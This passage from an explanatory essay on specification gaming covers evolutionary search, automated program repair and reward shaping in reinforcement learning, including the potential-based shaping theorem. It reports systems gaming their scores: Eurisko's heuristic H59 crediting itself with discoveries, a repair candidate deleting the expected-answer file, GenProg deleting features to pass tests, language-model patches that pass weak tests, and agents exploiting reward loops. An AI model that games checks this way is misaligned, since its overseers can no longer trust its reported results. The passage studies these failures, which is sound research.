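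Alternating the two scores eliminated the absurd models. The search used semblance for five to ten generations, then the full wave simulation for two to five. On part of the test model, the best results had an average error of about 12 per cent, and below 5 per cent over three quarters of the area. These results took 200 hours of computing for 20,000 evaluations of each score.

Later work put some of the geologists' knowledge into the search. Singh (2006), in *Application des algorithmes évolutionnaires à la détermination de modèles de vitesse*, observes that agreement between the images is generally not enough to determine the right speeds, so a search also needs geological information. *Automatic wave-equation migration velocity inversion using multiobjective evolutionary algorithms* describes a search with such rules, for example that speed increases with depth and changes slowly along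 a layer. These rules exclude the sandwiches, but to write them someone had to have already seen such solutions or be able to imagine them. On real data from the North Sea, Singh got good images around a salt dome but not of the dome itself.

Semblance gives partial credit in the sense that a better alignment earns a higher score. Making it all-or-nothing would have changed little, because some of the absurd models scored higher than the true one and so would have passed any threshold it could pass.

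### A heuristic that claimed other heuristics' discoveries

Douglas Lenat built the program Eurisko around 1980 to discover new concepts in fields such as mathematics, chip design and a naval war game. Like an evolutionary search, it kept a collection of rated candidates and made new ones by changing those that had done well, though it was not an evolutionary search in the strict sense. Some candidates were heuristics, rules of thumb for finding further concepts and conjectures, and Eurisko could rewrite these as well.

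A heuristic's value lies in what it helps to discover, so Eurisko needed to record which heuristic had contributed to what. The science writer George Johnson explains that each concept had a slot for its worth, with a maximum of 1000, and another for its creator. At first the creator was always Lenat, but over time more and more of the slots named heuristics. SAILDART (1981), an archive of files from Stanford's early AI laboratory, includes a log of a 1981 run with tasks marked "CreditTo H7".

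One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat was excited, but at first could not see why it rated so highly. H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared. Lenat had meant to reward heuristics that led to discoveries, but a heuristic's worth depended on whether it was listed as a discoverer.

H59 had no useful part that a search could build on, unlike an amplifier on the way to becoming an oscillator. It earned credit because heuristics could edit the record Eurisko used to rate them. The amount of credit per discovery didn't matter. Since heuristics could also edit any ordinary safeguard, Lenat moved a small amount of code out of their reach. A program-repair search later had a similar weakness, and one candidate deleted the files that held the expected answers.

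### What first-hand stories can show

One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure is possible, and it can also show how the failure came about if the researchers published the score and examined the winner. The radio meets this standard fairly well, although Bird and Layzell wrote only that "it seems" some circuits had amplified radio signals. Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002), published the same year, dropped this caution from its headline. It also quoted Bird's guess that "probably one sudden key mutation" let the circuits pick up radio frequencies, but Bird and Layzell's published account doesn't trace that history.

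The evidence for H59 is weaker because it rests on Lenat's own account, but that may change. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that the code turned up in public archives after his death and that a user has run Eurisko "with almost no changes". Other people can now study how it assigned credit, though a new run might not produce H59 again.

These stories can't show how often evolution surprises researchers. Lehman and colleagues presented their selection as "greatest hits" and made the contributors of every chosen story co-authors, so people had good reasons to send in their funniest failures. They suggest surveying researchers to measure how common surprise is, but the results would also depend on what people remember and choose to report. Of the 26 accounts Dharna and colleagues collected, 16 are first-hand and newly documented. They took the rest from interviews, papers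 and other public sources, in some cases checking details with the people involved. The first-hand accounts and checks make the individual stories more reliable, but they don't show how many experiments produced nothing odd.

Ordinary research papers have the opposite bias. Lehman and colleagues point out that, by convention, papers report only the final, successful experiments. A researcher who fixes a flawed fitness score early on will usually leave the problem out of the paper. Even for the radio, the failure rate can't be calculated from the published figures, because Bird and Layzell report that 10 of 20 runs succeeded but not how many of the others produced radios.

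People also notice some failures more easily than others. Researchers discovered the radios with an oscilloscope, the flying robot by watching a video, and the false maps by comparing them with a known answer. A map with one layer 20 per cent too fast would look normal, and nobody would retell the error as an anecdote. Collections of anecdotes therefore probably contain too many spectacular simulator bugs and too few plausible but wrong candidates, which partial credit would often be expected to produce. Researchers can come closer to counting failures in program repair, because they can check every accepted patch by hand or with tests that the search never used.

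## Program repairs that pass the tests by deleting features

An automated program repair system takes a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. It searches for a patch, a change to the code that makes the program pass every test. GenProg, which first appeared in 2009, uses evolutionary search to find patches. Its creators published their patches and tests, so other researchers could check how many of the reported repairs were real.

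### How GenProg makes and scores patches

In *GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012), each candidate is a full copy of the faulty program, stored as a tree of statements such as assignments, function calls and loops, along with a list of the statements that run during the failing test. GenProg changes only statements on that list. The population is 40 candidates, and a search lasts at most 10 generations before GenProg tries a second group of settings.

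Mutation picks a statement and, with equal probability, deletes it, inserts another statement after it, or swaps it with another. The other statement always comes from the same program, because GenProg never writes new code. This approach relies on the assumption that a program that lacks a check in one place probably has a similar check elsewhere. Crossover exchanges the ends of two candidates' lists.

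The fitness function is a weighted sum:

score = 1 × (tests of required behaviour passed) + 10 × (tests of the bug passed)

A candidate that doesn't compile scores 0. The search stops when a candidate passes every test, and GenProg then removes any edits that aren't needed to pass the tests.

One of the first programs GenProg repaired was nullhttpd, a small web server. Browsers use POST requests to send data to a server, and attackers could take over nullhttpd with a malformed one. Weimer (2013) recalls in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* that GenProg had five tests of normal behaviour, such as fetching a page, and one for the bug. GenProg fixed the bug by removing the POST feature. The table applies the weights above to four versions of the server, and assumes that the bug's test checks only whether the server is still running.

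| Version of the server | Score with the original tests | Score with an added test of normal POST requests |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | 5 | 6 |
| Ignores every request | 10 | 10 |
| POST removed | 15 | 15 |
| Correctly repaired | 15 | 16 |

With the original tests, a useless server scores twice as high as a working server with one bug, and removing POST scores the same as the correct repair. With the added test, the correct repair scores higher, so the search no longer stops after deleting POST. Weimer reports that adding a sixth test led to a high-quality repair.

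Later experiments on larger programs used different weights. In *Representations and Operators for Improving Evolutionary Software Repair*, Le Goues, Weimer and Forrest (2012) made the bug's tests count twice as much as all the others together. An unpatched program then gets a third of the maximum score, and a program that passes only the bug's tests gets two thirds. To save time, they scored each candidate on a random tenth of the other tests and ran the full set only if it passed that sample.

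### Why deletion scores well

To find the fault, GenProg concentrates its changes on statements that run during the failing test but not during the passing ones. Because the passing tests don't run these statements, deleting one can't make those tests fail unless the program stops compiling. If the bug's test only checks for a crash, deleting the code that crashes is enough to pass it.

Deletions are also easy to find. In a program of 5,000 statements, GenProg can delete a given statement in only one way, but it can insert any of about 5,000 statements after it. It tries deletion and insertion equally often, so a particular deletion comes up about 5,000 times as often as a particular insertion at the same place.

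Of the 16 final patches in *GenProg*, seven delete code and two combine deletion with insertion. Le Goues and colleagues inspected the patches and judged them acceptable. One patch to the php language closed a security hole by disabling the replacement of single characters in text. The researchers argued that disabling a feature is often a legitimate response to a security problem, much as administrators run a system in "safe mode". They accepted that it could do harm in other settings.

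### The empty list and the deleted answer file

When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only that the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time. This passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. Weimer says more tests again led to a better repair.

In another project, on repairing assembly code, the tests compared each program's output with a file of correct answers. One candidate deleted that file when it ran. Lehman and colleagues add that, with the file missing, the other candidates also received perfect scores, so many broken programs suddenly appeared perfect. A limit on processor time had a similar loophole, because programs that slept forever used none.

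A test that also compared the items in the list would have caught the sorting repair. Deleting the answer file would have got past any extra test that relied on it, so the researchers had to keep candidate programs away from the file, just as Lenat had to put some of Eurisko's code out of its heuristics' reach.

### Fifty-five reported repairs, two of them correct

*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) reported that GenProg fixed 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each. The bugs came from eight open-source programs with a total of 5.1 million lines of code and about 10,000 tests. Researchers then used bugs from the same collection to evaluate the repair systems RSRepair, which searches at random, and AE, which is deterministic.

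In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked all three sets of results. They applied the published patches, recompiled the programs, ran them on the test inputs and compared the outputs with the correct ones. They called a patch plausible if every output was right. They then studied each plausible patch by hand to see whether it really fixed the bug, and for each patch they judged incorrect, they gave a test that the patched program fails. For RSRepair they looked at only the first five patches for each bug.

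They also built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It makes an "if" statement always take the same branch, makes a function return early, or deletes a statement.

| System | Bugs attempted | Reported as fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch | Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
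| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 | all, by design |

The last column counts an inserted "return" or "exit" as a deletion, because the code after it no longer runs.

Two separate problems reduced GenProg's total from 55 to 2. Errors in the evaluation scripts account for 37 of the 53 bugs lost. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, and did not check the image. This let through 137 bad patches out of 155. For php, GenProg's scripts used the patched version of php to run the tests and misread its exit code, so a crash could count as a pass. Weimer had described this fault two years earlier, when GenProg's "fix" made php crash every time.

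Weak tests account for the other 16 bugs. Typically, one test exposed a fault in a feature that no other test used, so a patch could delete the feature and pass every test. Some patches left programs unable to do ordinary tasks such as decompressing non-empty files. One patch removed a faulty safety check from libtiff, which reopened an old security hole that let attackers run their own code.

Partial credit seems to have played little part in these repairs. RSRepair and Kali don't use it, yet they produced the same kind of wrong patch as GenProg, and Kali did at least as well while trying fewer than 1,700 candidates per bug. Qi and colleagues point out that most of the 105 bugs had only one failing test. For those bugs, the unpatched program already passed every other test, which left almost no room for partial credit. The wrong patches were accepted because they passed all the tests, which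 covered only part of the task.

Qi and colleagues also checked whether better tests would lead GenProg to correct patches. They repaired the scripts, added a test to expose each wrong patch, and repeated the runs that had produced them. GenProg found 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After they added tests against those, it found no patches.

The deletions had therefore not kept GenProg from finding correct repairs. In most cases it probably couldn't have built one, because it can only rearrange, copy and delete existing statements. SPR, a later system with a richer set of edits, could generate correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could generate only three of those patches. Stronger tests can reject wrong patches, but they don't help a search find a correct patch that its edits can't produce.

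The exact percentages may not carry over to other software. The GenProg team chose the bugs, and Qi and colleagues say 36 of the 105 were deliberate changes to a program's behaviour, not bugs. They also expect deletion to succeed less often where tests cover the faulty feature better.

### Patches checked with a second set of tests

Checking patches by hand is slow and takes judgment. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015), co-written by *GenProg*'s lead author, Claire Le Goues, instead used a second, independent set of tests to measure overfitting. A patch overfits when it passes the tests that guided the search but fails other tests of the same requirements.

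The study used 998 faulty versions of six small programs that students had written for a beginners' course in C. Each assignment had two sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the requirements, and a tool called KLEE generated the other from a model solution, with some tests added by hand. GenProg used the instructor's tests to find patches for 60 per cent of the 778 versions that failed at least one of them. Each patch passed every test that had guided it, but the median patch passed only 75 per cent of the generated tests, and the mean was 69 per cent. RSRepair, then called TrpAutoRepair, had the same median. When a program already passed most of its tests, both systems were as likely to break working behaviour as to fix a fault.

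More complete tests reduced the overfitting, but trimming patches to their essential edits made no difference. The source of the tests mattered most. Patches did much worse when they were generated using the generated tests and evaluated with the instructor's tests.

In an assignment to find the median of three numbers, one student's program failed only when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. GenProg's patch made the program return the third number in nearly every case where the second was smaller than the first. Only one of the six generated tests had a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number happened to be the median. The patched program passed all six tests, but it returns 8 instead of 6 as the median of 6, 2 and 8. It failed two of the instructor's seven tests, while the student's original had failed one.

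With a different random seed, GenProg made the program return the third number only when neither of the others was the median, which is correct for every input. Both patches passed all the tests, so which one GenProg produced depended on chance.

The students also overfitted. Smith and colleagues compared the students' final programs with the automatic patches and found no significant difference in how many generated tests they passed. The students could see how many of the instructor's tests they had passed, but not the tests themselves. So overfitting isn't unique to evolutionary search, at least for programs of about 20 lines written by beginners.

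### The GenProg team's response

*The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective by GenProg's creators, doesn't discuss Kali by name but agrees that tests describe only part of what a program should do. They now see GenProg's main contribution as proof that a computer can generate useful patches for real programs at all.

They think it is probably too strict to judge a patch by whether it matches the developer's own fix. Their example is openldap, a directory server that attackers could crash with a malformed request. GenProg's patch deleted the faulty loop. The deletion limited the server to 127 kinds of tag in a request, but nobody would notice because openldap defines only about 30.

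They also tested the php patch that disabled single-character replacement by replaying 12,000 past php requests on a patched web server. The share of responses that differed by even one byte was not statistically different from zero. They conclude that deleting a feature can be acceptable when a security hole is severe and no human is available to fix it.

This is a fair defence of those two patches, but it doesn't support the reported count of 55 repairs. Qi and colleagues had a failing test for every patch they rejected, so their own count doesn't depend on a strict comparison with the developers' fixes. GenProg's score also didn't reflect whether anybody used the deleted feature. The team found out that these deletions were harmless only by checking afterwards.

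### Wrong repairs by language models

Many newer repair systems use language models, which write a patch from the code and a description of the bug. Researchers often compare these systems on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source projects, with tests to judge each patch. The models usually don't have access to those tests while they work, so they have less opportunity than GenProg had to fit a patch to the tests.

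*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises two checks of patches submitted to SWE-bench. A manual review of 251 patches from SWE-Agent, a system that used GPT-4, found that 32 (12.75 per cent) were wrong but passed the tests. A study of three other systems found that on average 7.8 per cent of the patches that passed were wrong. By comparison, 105 of the 110 GenProg patches that passed their tests were wrong (95 per cent).

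The two newer figures probably don't measure the same thing. *What's in a Benchmark?* attributes the 7.8 per cent to a flaw in how SWE-bench validated patches, which seems closer to GenProg's script errors than to weak tests. There may also be wrong patches that this flaw doesn't explain. GPT-4 is several generations old, so neither figure is a good estimate for the best models of late 2026. The benchmark is also losing credibility. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cites an OpenAI audit from February 2026 titled *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

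*SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked part of the benchmark, and examined 100 patches that passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones. Of these, 47 had fundamentally wrong logic. Another 35 handled the main case but missed unusual ones, so many of them may be nearly right rather than structurally wrong. For 53 of the 500 problems, the stronger tests required details specific to the reference solution, so they could reject a valid repair. *SWE-ABS* suggests that training models to pass tests encourages wrong patches like these, but sorting 100 patches into types can't show that.

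Tests in everyday software projects can catch even fewer faulty changes than a benchmark's tests. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), language models rewrote 212 past changes to open-source projects. GPT-4o's versions passed the project's tests in 124 cases, but the researchers read all the code and found that a high pass rate didn't guarantee correct code. Developers often fix a bug or add a feature without adding a test for it, so the existing tests may never run the new code.

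Coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run programs on their own, often write their own tests to make up for this. Researchers usually check these tests by confirming that they fail on the faulty program and pass on the reference repair. The sorting test that GenProg satisfied with an empty list could have passed this check, since it would reject unsorted output and accept a correct sort. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) therefore adds a harder check. Across 619 tasks, it runs agents' tests on a range of correct and incorrect patches to see whether the tests accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones. However, it labels a patch correct if it passes the benchmark's official tests, so incorrect patches that pass those tests are mislabeled as correct.

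## Progress rewards that a reinforcement learner can collect repeatedly

A program repair system scores each patch once, after running the tests. With reward shaping, a reinforcement learner earns partial credit for each step of progress during the attempt. Booth, Knox and colleagues note that experts often replace all-or-nothing rewards with more frequent ones, which they design by trial and error.

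Frequent rewards create a problem that a single final score doesn't. If a step forward earns a reward and a step back carries no penalty, the learner can repeat the same steps and collect more reward than it would by finishing the task.

### Circling bicycles and regrowing shields

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) describe the classic case in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their learner had to balance a simulated bicycle and steer it to a goal 1,000 metres away. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

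Suppose each metre of approach earns one point and moving away loses none. A circle with a radius of 20 metres brings the bicycle 40 metres closer to a distant goal on one half of each lap and takes it 40 metres further away on the other. Each lap therefore earns 40 points, and 25 laps earn as much as riding to the goal. Riding straight earns about three times as many points per metre travelled, but the points stop at the goal, while the circles can go on indefinitely. Randløv and Alstrøm later solved the whole task.

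In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battle tasks from 2019, a separate learner controlled each unit in an army. The designers rewarded the learners for damage to enemy units, measured as lost hit points or shield points, but the game undid some of this damage because enemy units of the Protoss race regrow their shields. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the work, told Dharna and colleagues that the learners passed up chances to eliminate these units and instead repeatedly let the shields recover and damaged them again.

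Suppose a unit has 100 hit points and 50 shield points. Destroying it immediately earns the learners 150 points. Stripping its shield and waiting for it to recharge earns 50 points per cycle, so three cycles earn just as much, and the learners can still destroy the unit afterwards.

Removing the shaping reward did not end specification gaming in these battles. Jakob Foerster, another member of the team, recalls experiments without shaping in which the rewards rose as everyone had hoped, but because the learners had found a loophole in the simulator. When their units left the area where the learners could control them, StarCraft's built-in computer player took over and fought quite competently. The team fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary.

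### Targets and monsters that come back

A learner can also collect the same reward repeatedly without losing any progress, if the game keeps replacing whatever earns it. In 2016 OpenAI trained a learner on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's own score as the reward. Players are supposed to win the race, but they also score by hitting targets along the course. The learner found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, its average score was 20 per cent above that of human players, and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

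The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, which was reasonable for human players, who know that the aim of a race is to win. Dharna and colleagues point out that the failure depended on the layout of the game as well as on the reward. Items along a path encourage a learner to follow the path if it can collect each item only once, but to stay where it is if the items reappear. With a slightly different arrangement of targets, or no lagoon, the learner would probably not have gone in circles.

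A similar problem occurred in NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. The player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. Learners succeed so rarely that they can't learn from a reward for this alone, so researchers commonly use the game score, which also counts killing monsters, collecting gold and reaching deeper levels. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there.

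This is less absurd than circling in a lagoon, because fighting is part of playing NetHack well. But a kill on the first level earns points whether or not it still helps the player go deeper.

### Credit for an imitation of a subgoal

Giving each reward only once would prevent these loops. But a learner can also earn a one-time reward by doing something that only resembles the intended subgoal.

The flipped Lego block is an example from the stacking task in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), by Popov and colleagues. The robot arm had to reach for the brick and grasp it before stacking it. The reward for the height of the brick's bottom face applied only while the arm was not touching the brick, so holding the brick in the air earned nothing.

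When one brick sits on another of the same size, its bottom face is one brick's height above the table. The bottom face of a brick lying upside down on the table is at the same height. Flipping the brick could therefore earn about as much of this reward as stacking it, without any grasping. Krakovna and colleagues write that a fuller reward would check that the brick's top face is above its bottom face and that the bottom face lines up with the top of the other brick, and that it is easy to miss one of these conditions.

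In 2022 OpenAI researchers had a similar problem in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. They first trained a model to imitate human players in online videos, then trained it with reinforcement learning to obtain particular items. If a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory even though the player hasn't crafted it. The player can't use the item, but the reward function counted it as obtained.

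The learner collected its reward for a crafting table this way. A player needs a real table to make a wooden pickaxe, so the learner could get no further. The researchers believed this was the main reason it failed to learn even the steps for a pickaxe, one of the easier tools.

A second model avoided the phantom table after extra training on the first few minutes of human games, in which players nearly always make a real one. The researchers think this training let the model reach the later rewards for tools and ores often enough to learn from them. Once a learner can earn those rewards, an unusable table lowers its total. The phantom table was a local optimum, like the radios that scored below a true oscillator, and a better starting point was enough to avoid it.

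### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to reward progress without making loops profitable. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually an estimate of how promising the state is. A step from s to the next state s′ then earns, on top of the main reward,

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives t steps from now counts γ^t times as much as the same reward now. If γ is 1, F is the change in potential, so a fall subtracts as much reward as an equal rise adds.

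Suppose an attempt passes through the states s0, s1, s2 and so on up to sN. The discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(sN) − Φ(sN−1)]

The first bracket adds γΦ(s1) and the second subtracts it again. The second adds γ²Φ(s2) and the third subtracts it. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, because everything between the two ends cancels. Only this remains:

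γ^N Φ(sN) − Φ(s0)

The route between the first and last states does not affect the total. A loop of T steps that starts and ends at state s earns (γ^T − 1)Φ(s). Because γ^T is at most 1, this is zero or negative whenever Φ(s) is zero or positive. Without discounting, it is always zero.

Designers often use a negative potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. A single loop then earns a small positive amount, which looks like the old problem again. But if the learner loops for ever, these amounts add up to −Φ(s0), and reaching a goal with a potential of 0 also adds −Φ(s0). Looping therefore gains nothing over finishing. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the policy that was best without shaping is still the best with it. (Without discounting, the proof also assumes that every attempt eventually ends.)

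Ng and colleagues also proved that for any other form of shaping reward, there are tasks in which a worse policy earns the most reward, so a designer has to know something more about the task to use that form safely. They traced some well-known shaping "bugs" to rewards that lacked the potential form.

### One loop with numbers

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on this theorem, gives a small example. A bicycle moves along a row of four positions, with the goal after the fourth. Each step gives a reward of −1, except the final step into the goal, which gives 100. A naive designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step forward between positions. The alternative gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, which also add 3 for each step forward. The table compares the two methods for a bicycle at position 2, without discounting and with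 a potential of 0 at the goal.

| Shaping | Round trip to position 3 and back | Ride from position 2 to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 − 1 = −2 | −1 − 1 + 100 = 98 |
| Naive bonus | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 + 2 + 100 = 104 |
| Potential-based | 2 − 4 = −2 | 2 + 2 + 91 = 95 |

With the naive bonus, every round trip earns a point. After 104 round trips, the bicycle has earned as much as it would by riding to the goal, and it can still ride there. With potentials, a round trip loses 2 points, the same as without shaping. Every route from position 2 to the goal earns 3 points less than without shaping, because position 2 has a potential of 3.

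Now suppose γ is 0.9. The step from position 2 to position 3 gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4. The step back gives 0.9 × 3 − 6 = −3.3, which is discounted to −2.97 because it comes one step later. The round trip therefore gives −0.57, which matches (0.9² − 1) × 3.

Strong discounting can hide the fault in a naive bonus. When γ is 0.9, riding back and forth in a loop forever is worth 5.8 points, while riding to the goal is worth 84.8. When γ is 0.999, the loop is worth 501 points and riding to the goal is worth 104. A designer could therefore test the bonus with a low discount factor and see the bicycle reach the goal, then find it looping after raising the factor for a longer task.

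### Why a reward that cancels out can still help

Potential-based rewards cancel over a whole attempt, but the learner receives them one at a time. A step forward from position 2 earns one of these rewards immediately, while the reward of 100 is still two steps away.

Klassen's slides give the proof in terms of Q-values, the total reward a learner can expect after taking a given action in a given state. Shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so the order of the actions doesn't change. This is true for any policy, so nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal. If Φ(s) equaled the most reward the learner could expect from s onwards, the best action in each state would be the one with the highest immediate shaped reward.

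A good potential is therefore an estimate of future reward, and it can include partial credit for subgoals. In one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, the learner had to visit four numbered flags in order on a grid and then reach a goal. It lost a point per step. One of their potentials was −t × (4.5 − n)/5, where n is the number of flags visited and t is an estimate of the number of steps needed. If t is 50, the potential starts at −45 and rises by 10 with each flag.

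A learner usually starts with arbitrary estimates of its Q-values and corrects them as it gains experience. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner whose initial estimates come from the potentials makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives the shaping rewards. A potential therefore works like an initial guess that experience can correct, whereas a naive bonus keeps adding reward however much the learner has learned.

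### Safe shaping that doesn't speed up learning

The theorem establishes which policies are optimal, but does not guarantee that the learner will find one. If the potential measures straight-line distance and a wall is in the way, the learner will at first be led into the wall, and training may end before it finds the way round. Deception, in which small improvements lead away from the best solution, is therefore still possible.

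Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, tested the difference between safe and useful shaping in Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car must drive up one side of a valley to gain the momentum to get out the other. The car loses a point per step, and an attempt ends when it reaches the goal or after 200 steps. They trained PPO, a standard learning method, ten times with each of three kinds of shaping.

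Lidayan and colleagues first rewarded the car directly for its distance from the bottom of the valley. It got further up the slopes early in training, but eventually learned to avoid the goal, because reaching it ended the rewards. Next they used the same distance as a potential. This removed the incentive to avoid the goal, but the car learned no faster than without shaping. They suggest that this was because the car lost the reward for climbing whenever it rolled back, which it has to do to gain momentum.

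Finally, they based the reward on the greatest distance the car had reached so far in training, slightly smoothed. Rolling back no longer reduced the reward, and repeating an old climb no longer added to it. The car learned to reach the goal sooner and didn't exploit the reward.

Results on a more complicated robot were also mixed. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compared ordinary and potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot and found that potentials sped up learning only marginally but made it much less sensitive to the size of the rewards. This fits the theorem, because doubling a potential leaves the best policy unchanged, while doubling an ordinary bonus can change which policy is best. Designers usually set these sizes by trial and error, so the lower sensitivity saves them work even if training takes just as long.

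Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit also depends on the learner's initial Q-values and on the main reward. They improve it by adding a constant to every potential, which keeps the preferences between states the same. Because of discounting, raising every potential by 100 when γ is 0.99 lowers the reward for each ordinary step by 1. A learner whose Q-values start at 0 will then tend to rate the actions it has tried below those it hasn't, and so explore more.

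### Potentials over the learner's whole history

The greatest distance so far is not a potential in Ng and colleagues' sense, because it depends on what happened earlier and not only on where the car is now. Lidayan and colleagues extended the theory to potentials that depend on everything the learner has experienced in training. (BAMDP stands for Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, a way of describing a task in which the learner's knowledge counts as part of the state.)

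They proved that such a potential is eventually safe if it never falls during training and has an upper limit. Within each attempt the shaping rewards still telescope, so they can favour one policy over another only through the potential at the end. Under these conditions, the potential's increases must eventually become small, and after that shaping can favour a worse policy only by a negligible amount. The proof doesn't bound how long this takes.

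The result is useful for novelty rewards, which encourage a learner to explore. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Whidden (2024), who trained a learner to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it whenever the screen looked different enough from every screen it had stored. The learner left the first room quickly, then stayed at a spot in the starting town with animated water, flowers and people walking about. These combined at random to produce new screens, and waiting there was easier than travelling to the next town. Whidden fixed this by requiring a bigger difference between screens.

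The number of stored screens never falls, but with random animation it has practically no upper limit. Lidayan and colleagues tested a potential with a clear limit, the number of different levers tried so far out of 100. Only one lever gave a reward. The learner tried more levers than it did without shaping, and still settled on the rewarding one. When they instead gave it a bonus for varying its last ten pulls, it could collect that bonus indefinitely, and it kept switching between the rewarding lever and the others.

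Potentials over the learner's history can also help when training produces a learning algorithm instead of a single policy. In another experiment, the algorithm had ten pulls on two slot machines, one paying out 10 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent. Lidayan and colleagues wanted it to spend fewer pulls on exploration, so they rewarded pulls of whichever machine paid out first. When they gave this reward directly, the resulting algorithm stuck with the first machine to pay out, even if it was the worse one. Using the count of those pulls as a potential instead sped up training, and the final algorithm was optimal.

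### Potentials at the end of an attempt

The telescoping sum leaves only the potentials of the first and last states. The first is the same for all attempts from the same start, but the last depends on where the attempt ends, and so on what the learner did. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how this final potential can change which policy is best.

In his example, the learner chooses between two end states. One gives a main reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000. The other gives a main reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The start has a potential of 0, so with shaping the first choice earns 1000γ and the second earns 100 + 10γ. The second choice is correct, but the first earns more whenever γ is above about 0.1, as it nearly always is in practice.

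Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the shaping reward for the final step. He found that this only moves the problem back a step, because the total then depends on the potential of the second-to-last state. The potential has to be zero wherever an attempt ends, even if it ends only because time runs out. The final step then cancels whatever the learner gained from rising potentials. A state can keep its usual potential in attempts that continue past it.

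With several learners, a nonzero potential at the end of an episode can create a new stable outcome. Grześ uses a two-player game whose possible results are worth 10, 9 and −10 to each player. Neither player has a reason to settle for −10, but a large enough potential on that result makes both aim for it.

The rule about ends would also stop the arm from profiting by flipping a Lego brick. Suppose the main reward is for a correct stack, and the height of the brick's bottom face is used only as a potential. The arm gains reward when it flips the brick but loses it when the attempt ends, so flipping has no net benefit, although the arm may still waste time on it early in training.

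### Wrong main rewards

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the main reward even when that policy is not what the designer wanted. Krakovna and colleagues describe the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward that lacks the potential form, but the game score was the learner's entire reward. Adding potentials to it would therefore have left circling in the lagoon as rewarding as before. For potentials to guide the boat safely along the course, someone would first have had to replace the score with a reward for finishing the race.

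An all-or-nothing main reward can also be wrong. Klissarov and colleagues (2024) trained a learner to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down in NetHack's dungeon, and guided it with a language model's judgments of what looked like progress. The learner was credited with success in 40 per cent of attempts, far more than they had expected, but it never left the first level. It had learned to kill and eat a yellow mold, which makes the player hallucinate, so that every monster keeps changing its appearance. When one of them eventually looked like the Oracle, the reward function counted the task as complete.

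Dharna and colleagues report that earlier methods had not found this exploit. Klissarov and colleagues suspected that the language model's guidance had made the learner explore more widely and so reach rarer parts of the game. Better guidance can therefore make a fault in the main reward easier to find.

### Why the theorem doesn't help with finished candidates

Potential-based shaping doesn't prevent misleading partial credit in evolutionary search the way it does in reinforcement learning, because a fitness function gives each finished candidate a single score. A sorting program or a circuit layout isn't a sequence of states, so there are no intermediate potentials to cancel. Adding a potential to a candidate's score has the same effect as leaving one on an end state in Grześ's example, and it can rank the wrong candidate first.

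Sometimes the score comes from a sequence of states, as when a simulated robot walks across a room. A designer could then add a potential-based reward at every step. But if all the robots start in the same state and the potential is zero at the end, these rewards change every robot's total score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. The rewards help a reinforcement learner because it learns from individual steps, but they would give no guidance to evolutionary selection, which uses only the total.

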